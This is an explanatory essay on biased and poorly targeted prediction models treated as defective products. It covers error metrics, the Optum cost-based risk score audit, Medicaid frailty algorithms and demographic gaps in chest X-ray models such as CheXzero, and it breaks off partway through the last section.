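# Biased and Flawed AI Models as Defective Products in Healthcare and Education

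## What it means for a prediction product to fail its users

A prediction model is a program that turns data about a person into a score, a label or a recommendation, using patterns learned from past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, clinics use them to read scans, and schools use them to grade essays or find students who may drop out. In 2024 about seven in ten US hospitals reported having prediction models built into their electronic health records. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learned from large amounts of text and answer in words. They do much the same job when someone describes a symptom and asks whether to see a doctor. Researchers often test LLMs with vignettes, which are short written cases, real or invented, and compare the model's advice with a clinician's.

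A prediction product can be inaccurate, biased or useless without being the other two, although critics often make these criticisms together. Telling these failures apart requires some terms, most of which are about counting errors.

### From data to a decision

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers started with data on 5,909 patients. The model's target, or label, meaning the quantity it should predict, was malignancy. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers in past cases as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model gives a score, in this case the probability that the tumour is malignant. A threshold turns the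 score into a yes or no, which a surgeon uses to choose between advanced and conservative surgery.

The target a model is trained to predict deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Malignancy is one of the most reliable targets, because pathologists can check a tumour once it has been removed. Urgency in an emergency department is much less reliable. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, trained a model on German ambulance records to sort patients by urgency, and found on manual review that about 30% of the recorded categories were wrong. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would put about three in ten patients in the wrong category. Often nobody can measure the outcome that matters, so developers use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as a visit to the doctor in place of an illness. Any difference between the two then affects the model's scores.

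Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold be chosen on medical grounds, not statistical ones. Surgeons often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold allows up to 19 needless operations for every necessary one, and a 40% threshold allows up to three for every two. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary operation. Two hospitals that buy the same model but set different thresholds are in effect giving their patients different products, because a patient with the same predicted risk could be sent for advanced surgery at one hospital and not at the other.

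### A thousand people

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for an illness, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. These are subgroups, meaning sets of users or patients who share a trait such as sex, race, age, income or first language. The base rate, the share of each group that has the illness, is 10% in both.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ill people the model catches | 72 | 10 | 82 |
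| Ill people the model misses | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Healthy people it leaves alone | 684 | 171 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 67% | 53% | 65% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches. The share it misses is its miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is 10% in group A and 50% in group B. The overall sensitivity of 82% does not show this gap because 80 of the 100 ill people are in group A. If the model had caught nobody in group B, overall sensitivity would still be 72%.

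The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags. A performance gap is the difference between two subgroups on one measure. This model has a gap of 40 percentage points in sensitivity but none in false-positive rate, so anyone who reports a gap has to say which measure it concerns.

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a doctor looking at a flag wants to know. It depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of group A were ill, precision would be about 15% at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. The doctor also needs to know how likely someone without a flag is to be ill. In group A, 8 of the 692 people without a flag are ill, or about 1 in 87. In group B, it is 10 of 181, or about 1 in 18.

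Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most natural-sounding measure but the least helpful. The model gets 93.7% of the 1,000 right, but a program that flagged nobody would get 90%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when a condition is rare. In group B the model scores 90.5%, barely better than flagging nobody, though it finds ten ill people whom that program would miss. Accuracy can even fall when a model's probabilities are improved, as it did at the 10% threshold when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit a new set of patients.

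All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table is consistent with very different AUCs for group B. Suppose the ten ill people the model caught there have the ten highest scores. If the ten it missed are just under the threshold, above all the healthy people it did not flag, the AUC is 0.975, and a slightly lower threshold for group B would catch all ten without flagging any more healthy people. If the ten it missed have the lowest scores in the group, the AUC is 0.5, and lowering the threshold would flag every healthy person before catching any of them. A sensitivity of 50% can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which is quick to fix, or from a model that carries no useful information about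 half the ill patients, which calls for new data or a new model.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk have the outcome. A high AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC but would put even women at extreme risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. The actual model also underestimated risk, though less severely. When tested on 894 women, it had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. At the 10% threshold, it still identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours.

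### Three complaints that people run together

A complaint that a model is inaccurate concerns everyone it is used on. In the example, 18 of 100 ill people go home without being flagged. Whether that is too many depends on how many the clinic missed before it had the model.

A prediction product can be less accurate for one group and still help both, while a worthless product may show no gap between groups at all. If an outcome is equally common in groups A and B, a program that flags 5% of people at random will have, on average, the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision in both. It would pass a test for performance gaps without helping anyone.

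Such gaps are harder to measure in real patients than in an invented table. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts deaths in a US intensive care unit. Its AUC was 0.89 overall and 0.86 for Black patients. The area under a, curve plotting precision against sensitivity dropped much more, from 0.61 overall to 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. But this measure falls when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% overall, so some of the drop would have appeared even if the model worked equally well for them. In a statistical test, the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, with no significant difference between men and women. So there is probably a racial gap, but the larger drops probably exaggerate it.

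Whether a model serves the purpose someone bought it for depends on what happens after the prediction, so a table of its errors cannot settle the question. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented but medically plausible case. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats patients who benefit little and withholds treatment from those who would have benefited. The untreated patients die sooner, as predicted, so the model's ranking of patients looks as good as before, or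 better.

The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. It does not estimate how often this happens in real hospitals, though its simulations produce the effect without extreme assumptions. The paper also shows that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for the decision. Good predictions after deployment are therefore weak evidence of benefit, at least when the prediction determines who gets treated.

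Most failures of purpose are more ordinary than this. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions, the first of which is what decision the tool changes. It says a tool with no linked action is rarely ready for practice. If the clinic in the example has no appointments for the 127 people flagged, flagging them doesn't help the 82 who are ill.

### Who the user is

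Whether a prediction product does what its user needs depends on who counts as the user. There are at least three candidates: the hospital or school district that buys it, the doctor or teacher who operates it, and the patient or student being judged, who seldom had any say in the purchase.

The buyer, the nurse and the patient want only some of the same things. The buyer has to consider budgets and staffing. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) describes how one buyer, the Wisconsin hospital system UW Health, tests models on its own patients, has clinicians review the target, and considers the alarm rate and cost-effectiveness as well as fairness and health outcomes. A nurse on a busy ward may care most about precision, since 45 of the 127 flags in the example are false. An ill person in group B cares about sensitivity in that group,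 where the model misses about half of those who are ill.

The harm a prediction product does depends as much on what its errors lead to as on how often they occur. In a clinic, a false positive usually leads to a further test, with some worry and expense. In a school, it may lead to an accusation of cheating or a label that changes how teachers see a child. A false-positive rate of 5% may therefore be unjust to students even if it would only be a nuisance to patients.

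A prediction product can satisfy its buyer and still fail the people it judges. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues this about software that screens job applicants through recorded video interviews or small games. Employers save money and gain a legal defence, even if the scores don't predict job performance. Applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a high score. Narayanan considers this a harm even when scores don't differ by race or sex, and notes that it falls mostly on people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres.

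The 2015 edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 9000, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) revises, tied a product's quality to customer satisfaction and to its "intended and unintended impact on relevant interested parties". It defined a defect as a failure to meet a requirement "related to an intended or specified use", as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Defect*. A note there rightly cautions that the word has legal connotations, since its everyday and legal meanings differ. In the everyday sense, a product is defective when it does not do what its users need. Under the EU's revised product liability directive (Council of the EU, 2024), courts consider the safety that the public may expect rather than "fitness for use", although if a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, failure to do so counts. An essay grader that gives meaningless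 marks is therefore plainly defective in the everyday sense but may not be in the legal one.

### Whether the system works at all

The best-known case for putting function first is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst. The paper argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether an AI system is ethical or fair without first asking whether it works or benefits anyone. They therefore accept the seller's description of the product and propose remedies aimed at the values behind its use, when ordinary requirements, such as proof that the product does what its maker advertises, might protect people sooner.

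One taxonomy, based on a set of case studies, divides functional failures into four types. Some tasks are impossible, either conceptually, such as reading criminality from a face, or practically, because the necessary data do not exist. Engineering failures come from poor design, faulty implementation or missing safety features. Post-deployment failures appear only in use, when patients differ from those in the training data, somebody attacks the system, or staff use it in ways nobody foresaw. Communication failures are false or inflated claims about what the product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies this taxonomy to general-purpose AI and adds that definite statements about function are harder to make there because representative tests are hard to design.

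Hiring software fits the argument well. Narayanan observes that vendors advertise their bias audits but have never, to his knowledge, let outsiders audit whether the scores predict anything. One video tool gave the same interview a much higher score after testers added a bookshelf to the background. Medicine fits less well. Among US hospitals that used prediction models in 2024, more reported checking at least some of them for accuracy (82%) than for bias (74%). A product also needs more than accuracy to work. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) borrows the idea of validity from the social sciences to ask whether the quantity a model predicts suits the decision at hand, and argues that developers should consider this before they build anything.

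The functionality view leaves open where bias belongs. It puts "does it work?" before "is it fair?", but for the model in the example, the answer to the first question depends on which patients are tested. The model works tolerably well on the average patient but misses half the cases in group B, which looks like an engineering failure that happens to fall on one group. So the question of whether the model works already includes part of the question of whether it is fair. The four types also leave open how large a gap makes a product defective, and what to do if a repair for group B makes the model worse for group A.

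Roller and colleagues would not withdraw a model merely because it performs unequally. They want it to come with something like a medicine's package insert, listing results for each subgroup, and they think a biased model with clear warnings can still help where doctors have no other support. That seems right for some clinics and wrong for others, and the performance gap alone doesn't show which. If nobody in group B had any screening before, the model finds ten ill people who would have been missed. If doctors were already finding 14 of the 20 and now stop looking when no flag appears, the product has harmed group B, regardless of how it performs for group A.

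## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for people with several serious chronic illnesses. Members get dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, which should prevent some of the crises that put people in hospital. Places are expensive, so organisers use commercial risk scores to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted each patient's future cost, which hospitals used as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

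The audit did not name the product. Senator Wyden (2024) identified its developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and New York's regulators named the product as Impact Pro in a letter covered by Government Technology. An early summary of the audit, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), reported that the product influenced the care of over 70 million people. By industry estimates, health systems applied scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

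### Why the developers chose spending

Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. To identify them, they would have had to estimate how each patient would fare with and without it, which is a hard causal question. They assumed instead that the patients with the greatest health needs would benefit most, so they only had to predict those needs. Insurance data don't record future health needs, so the developers chose to predict total medical spending in the coming year. Sicker people do cost more on average, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" someone's needs, and that it is in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

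There were alternatives to predicting cost. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that only practical barriers prevent us from measuring. Health needs are of the second type. A detailed assessment of every patient would be expensive, but hospital records already contain diagnoses and laboratory results.

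The score drew on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but excluded race. *Predictive Models* (Wickstrom 2011), a slide presentation by an Optum executive, shows how an earlier version of Impact Pro added up such facts. For a man in his late fifties or early sixties with diabetes and heart failure, it predicted $28,292 of spending in the next year. Diabetes contributed $1,851 of this, and a hospital stay for diabetes in the past three months contributed $10,423. A large weight makes sense because a recent stay is a sign of severe illness. A stay also depends on the patient reaching a hospital and a doctor deciding to admit him, so an equally ill man who stayed at home would get a much lower score.

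Predicting cost instead of illness matters because Black patients in the audit received less care for the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues found that their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may have been barriers to care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if they often got care late.

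### One score, two checks

The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The data included each patient's score, along with their spending and health the following year, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. The audit tested whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. It tested this separately for spending and for illness.

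Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts depend on a doctor having diagnosed the conditions, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed worse health among Black patients with the same score. According to the study's calculations, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

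Both results can hold at once. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, but a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same illnesses. A White patient who will cost $10,000 then has five illnesses, while a Black patient who will cost $10,000 has 5.9 on average. A model that predicts $10,000 for both is right about cost but treats the sicker patient as equal to the healthier one. Predicting cost better would not help, because an accurate cost model has to reproduce the $1,800 difference.

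The industry's own tests were therefore unlikely to find the problem. Wickstrom reported that a new version of Impact Pro explained 26.0% of the variation in spending, up from 22.9%. This was a real improvement in predicting spending, but it didn't measure how well the score predicted illness. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by cost when it compared the ten most widely used scores. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than the kinds researchers usually look for.

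Selection counts alone could also have wrongly suggested a bias in favour of Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of risk scores. They were over-represented because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, but their share was still too low given how much sicker they were.

### How many Black patients missed out

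To estimate how far the score had lowered the Black share of selected patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without the disparity. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

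The best-known number from the audit, 46.5%, describes what a list would look like if it had no racial gap in health at the cut-off. It isn't a forecast of what a better product would achieve, because the swaps used illnesses that the hospital recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict. No model could have had that data in advance.

UnitedHealth replied that the score was only one input to selection and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The audit contains some evidence on the doctors' role. Primary-care doctors received information on every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that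 was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have corrected a little of the bias, but they left most of it in place.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, using the same method for each and leaving out race. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would be active in the coming year. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, in data kept out of training.

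| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected as many patients as the model trained on spending, but its patients had about 41% more chronic conditions, and the share who were Black was nearly twice as high. These figures are a better guide to what a hospital could have bought than the 46.5% figure, because they come from models that used past data to predict the future.

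The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured people across the country and found the same bias as at the hospital. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

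### Was it a defective product?

A hospital that bought the score to find its sickest patients got a list with less illness in it than another list of the same length could have had. Even a hospital indifferent to racial equality would have had reason to want the correction, which is why this case so strongly supports treating bias as a product defect. In the invented clinic with groups A and B, a model could conceivably serve the average patient well and group B badly. Here, much of the score's error in identifying illness was error about Black patients, and changing what the score predicted improved both its overall performance and its performance for Black patients.

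Because the number of places was fixed, the correction would have moved some places from healthier White patients to sicker Black patients. The case for this change depends on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which the audit did not test. If a nurse's attention helps moderately ill people more, a count of chronic conditions is also a poor target.

A payer that wanted to control its costs could object that the score did what it was bought to do. The researchers conceded much of this in their early summary, writing that from the private perspective cost "is being appropriately optimized". UnitedHealth thanked them for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". Wickstrom's slides partly support the company. They labelled the care-management model as a predictor of future costs, listed a separate model for the likelihood of a hospital stay, and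 offered the same software to underwriters for setting premiums. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst interviewed by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital used it.

But the slides also told buyers that the software would "identify members at greatest risk for future healthcare problems". The ISO vocabulary defines a defect in relation to an intended or specified use, and identifying these members was the specified use for care management. The product would have been less defective if the same score had been labeled "predicted cost".

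The objection also depends on the doubtful assumption that total spending is the right target for a payer that cares only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes raise spending on primary care and home help, and that any savings come from preventing emergencies. A payer looking for savings should therefore try to predict which patients will have avoidable costs. The patients selected by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total spending. Black patients made up 21.0% of those it selected, compared with 14.1% under the total-spending model. So even a payer concerned only with money had probably bought a model trained on the wrong target, though these figures don't prove that enrolling the selected patients would have saved money.

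Predicting spending is appropriate for some other purposes. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) explains that projected spending can inform insurers' prices and reserves, but may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets extra care. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses a formula that predicts spending to set its payments to private insurers, though such a formula can still need correcting. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested adjustments to it using data on 4.4 million people. In their tests, the adjustments raised payments for minority racial and ethnic groups to levels the researchers considered fair, without making the formula fit spending worse overall.

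Sometimes the buyer's aim conflicts with the patients' interests. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could concentrate on those likely to leave soon and free up beds. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed help away from them. The developers abandoned it before deployment. Correcting that bias might well have made the product less effective at freeing up beds.

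Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, generalises this criticism, arguing that most definitions of bias measure departures from what the decision-maker wants, such as profit. In one of his examples, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to be most profitable, and passes over a Black woman because the algorithm predicts that she will have children. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased, since it maximises profit as intended. Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worst off. His argument shows a limit of calling biased models defective. Hospitals had a reason to fix a defective score because they wanted to find ill people, but an insurer that profited from overlooking them would not.

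### After the audit

New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019 that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". They told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The researchers who ran the audit were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped it would put the new target into a later version. But Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He did not name or count them, so his testimony is weak evidence about any particular product. The audit's figures are for software from more than a decade ago.

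Obermeyer also said that many developers still sell cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted public insurance programmes to use their buying power by paying only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what they predict and whose predictions remain accurate in independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Buyers could check this without examining the software's inner workings.

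Such a check still depends on someone choosing the right outcome to test against. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not be predicting. An evaluator names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the real goal and one forbidden outcome. A hospital could name active illness as acceptable and high spending as forbidden. The test recalibrates the model's output for each outcome and compares the errors. The model passes only if its errors are reliably smaller for every acceptable outcome than for the forbidden one. A model that fails might still be sound, since the test can miss a real difference. But Coston thinks developers should respond to a failure by reconsidering their choice of target, whereas a conventional fairness repair would only adjust the model's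 outputs.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more pessimistic about validity checks. It argues that a conventional check would have cleared the cost model because cost reliably measures how much care people use. However, an evaluator who checks the model against people's need for care would find that it fails, as the audit did, and may not require much data to do so. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the audit's three prediction targets using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

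The problem now has higher stakes in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires states to impose work requirements on some adults by January 2027, with exemptions for people who are "medically frail". States use algorithms to identify these people from insurance claims. According to *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026), most states adapted their algorithms from tools that predict death or spending, which were never meant to find working-age adults who struggle with daily tasks. People the algorithms miss could lose their insurance.

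Basu and Berkowitz simulated the algorithms of 17 states on survey data from 75,043 adults. On average, the algorithms identified 31.4% of adults with a disability, with state results ranging from 14.3% in Florida and Arizona to 45.4% in New York. They then simulated a redesign that accepts more diagnoses, combines records from different providers and drops the requirement for a doctor's certificate, which identified 45.6%. The gap in sensitivity between Black and White adults narrowed slightly, from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points, while the gap between Native American and White adults fell from 11.6 to 6.3.

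This looks like another case in which a better product is also a fairer one, but the evidence is weaker than in the 2019 audit. The researchers had no claims data for these people. They assumed from earlier studies that claims would reveal a Black adult's condition less often than a White adult's (58% of the time against 72%), so the racial gap partly results from that assumption. The redesign also uses looser criteria, which will nearly always catch more true cases. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the number of places fixed, so their gain in illness found could come only from choosing different patients.

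## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some patients

The hospital risk score failed because its developers chose the wrong target. Models that read chest X-rays usually have sensible targets, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and the best of them are accurate on average. Some still miss disease more often in women, Black patients and younger adults. The cause matters when judging these models as products, because a badly placed threshold is much easier to fix than a model that can't recognise disease in some group.

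Much of the recent evidence concerns CheXzero, a research model that learned to read chest X-rays without labelled cases. Its developers trained it to match X-rays from a Boston hospital with the reports that radiologists had written about them. To check an X-ray for pneumonia, a user enters "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence fits the image better. It can therefore look for almost any condition a user can name. Because nobody labelled the training images, there was also some reason to hope that the model would pick up fewer human biases.

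### Accurate on average, uneven across patients

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero on five public datasets. Three came from the United States (Boston, Stanford and Bethesda), one from Alicante, Spain, and one from Hanoi, Vietnam. The datasets ranged from 5,323 to 357,167 images, and only those from Boston and Stanford recorded race. The researchers mainly measured how often the model cleared patients who were ill.

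The researchers could compare CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 of the Stanford images. The model performed as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.917 for a widened central chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). But its miss rates differed more between women and men, and between Black and White patients, than the radiologists' did on average. The difference was especially large between Black women and White men.

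The comparison with radiologists is weaker than its statistics make it seem. One of the reported P values has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, which is too small to be justified by 666 images. The test probably treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as independent evidence. Black women account for 2.6% of images in the full Stanford dataset. If the 666 images have the same mix, only about 17 show Black women, and only the ill ones count towards a miss rate. The reference diagnoses also came from radiologists reading the same kind of image. If radiologists in general overlook a disease in some group, the reference diagnoses will omit it too, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

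The Boston images provide firmer evidence because there are so many of them. The researchers used them to test how often the model reported "no finding" for patients who had an abnormality. It made this error more often for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and even more often for Black women. Among women, the error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The researchers found similar disparities in the Stanford, Bethesda and Hanoi data.

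In the Spanish data, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that each had more than 100 cases and that CheXzero detected with an AUC of at least 0.7. The miss rates of women and men differed by more than 5 points for 31 of them. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. Its reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points looks far too narrow, because there were only 102 cases. If about half were women, the margin of error would be roughly 15 to 20 points either way. A 5-point gap could easily be chance for a finding this rare. The age gaps are harder to dismiss because they exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. However, one of these, a 100-point gap for breathing tubes in the neck, probably reflects very few patients in one age group.

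CheXzero's reputation as an expert-level reader also needs qualifying. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets*, tested it on 37 tasks in six public datasets and found an average AUC of only 0.65. On some rare or ambiguously labelled findings, CheXzero and two similar models performed close to chance. A hospital buying one model for every finding would get a poor product for all its patients on those tasks, and a fairness correction would not fix it.

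### Race, sex and age as shortcuts

Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero's gaps arise partly because the model detects patients' sex, age and race. They took 480 Boston X-rays balanced by these traits and, without changing CheXzero, trained a simple program to predict the traits from the model's internal description of each image. The program reached an AUC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists who looked at the same images could often tell a patient's sex, were much worse at judging age and did barely better than chance on race.

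A model that can infer these traits may use them as a shortcut, relying on a pattern in its training data that has no clinical basis. If young women in the training data rarely had pneumonia, the model could learn to give a lower pneumonia score to any image that looks like a young woman's chest. A young woman with pneumonia would then need more obvious signs of it than an older man for her score to cross the threshold.

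The best evidence that this happens comes from an earlier MIT study with the same lead author, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, varying the task, training method and settings. They then measured how well each model's internal features predicted patients' traits, and how unequal its errors were. Models whose features better predicted these traits tended to have more unequal errors. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models recognising normal X-rays, 0.71 for race in models detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung.

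These strong correlations don't prove that the models used the traits. The paper itself notes that a model can encode a patient's race without relying on it. Other things in the image may also differ between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that apparent sex differences in chest X-ray models often come from tubes, drains and other devices that are more common in one sex. Still, the concern isn't limited to CheXzero. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found that in a different model, even the features most closely tied to disease differed by sex and race.

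If shortcuts cause the gaps, telling the model about the patient might help or harm. When researchers in the CheXzero study changed the test sentences to forms such as "The female patient has pneumonia", the disparities shrank for lung opacity and for normal X-rays but not for pneumonia. Wording also matters for general-purpose LLMs. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found ten significant demographic differences with basic prompts and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

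### Corrections that did not carry over to new hospitals

The MIT team also tried to remove the gaps through training. One method makes the model focus on the group it currently serves worst. Another uses a second program to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features, and penalises the model for correct predictions until the features reveal little about the group. Both methods worked well on new patients from the Boston hospital. In ordinary models, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The best corrected models closed this gap with almost no loss of AUC.

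The researchers then ran the models on images from five other datasets. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but this often wasn't true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. In the other eight, it was a reasonable guide, and it was an almost perfect one when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the trait was age.

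Fairness may be less portable than accuracy because a correction fits the relationship between patients' traits and disease in the training data, and this relationship varies between hospitals. About 40% of the Boston images had no finding, compared with 10% of those from Stanford. Yang and colleagues trained one uncorrected model at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays, and it wrongly cleared women and men at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The team chose a new threshold for each dataset, so an outdated threshold doesn't explain the gap.

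A developer who has no data from the next hospital can still improve the chances of a small gap there. Across 42 tests at other sites, choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. For a hospital buying a finished product, a fairness test on the vendor's own data is weak evidence that the model will be fair there. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, telling hospitals to "thoroughly evaluate any external models on your own data".

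### A single threshold or weaker detection

In the CheXzero study, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Lower scores overall for those groups would produce this pattern if the same threshold applied to everyone. Yang and colleagues did use a single threshold, the one that maximised sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. If the model were simply worse at detecting disease in young women, it would be expected to make more of both errors.

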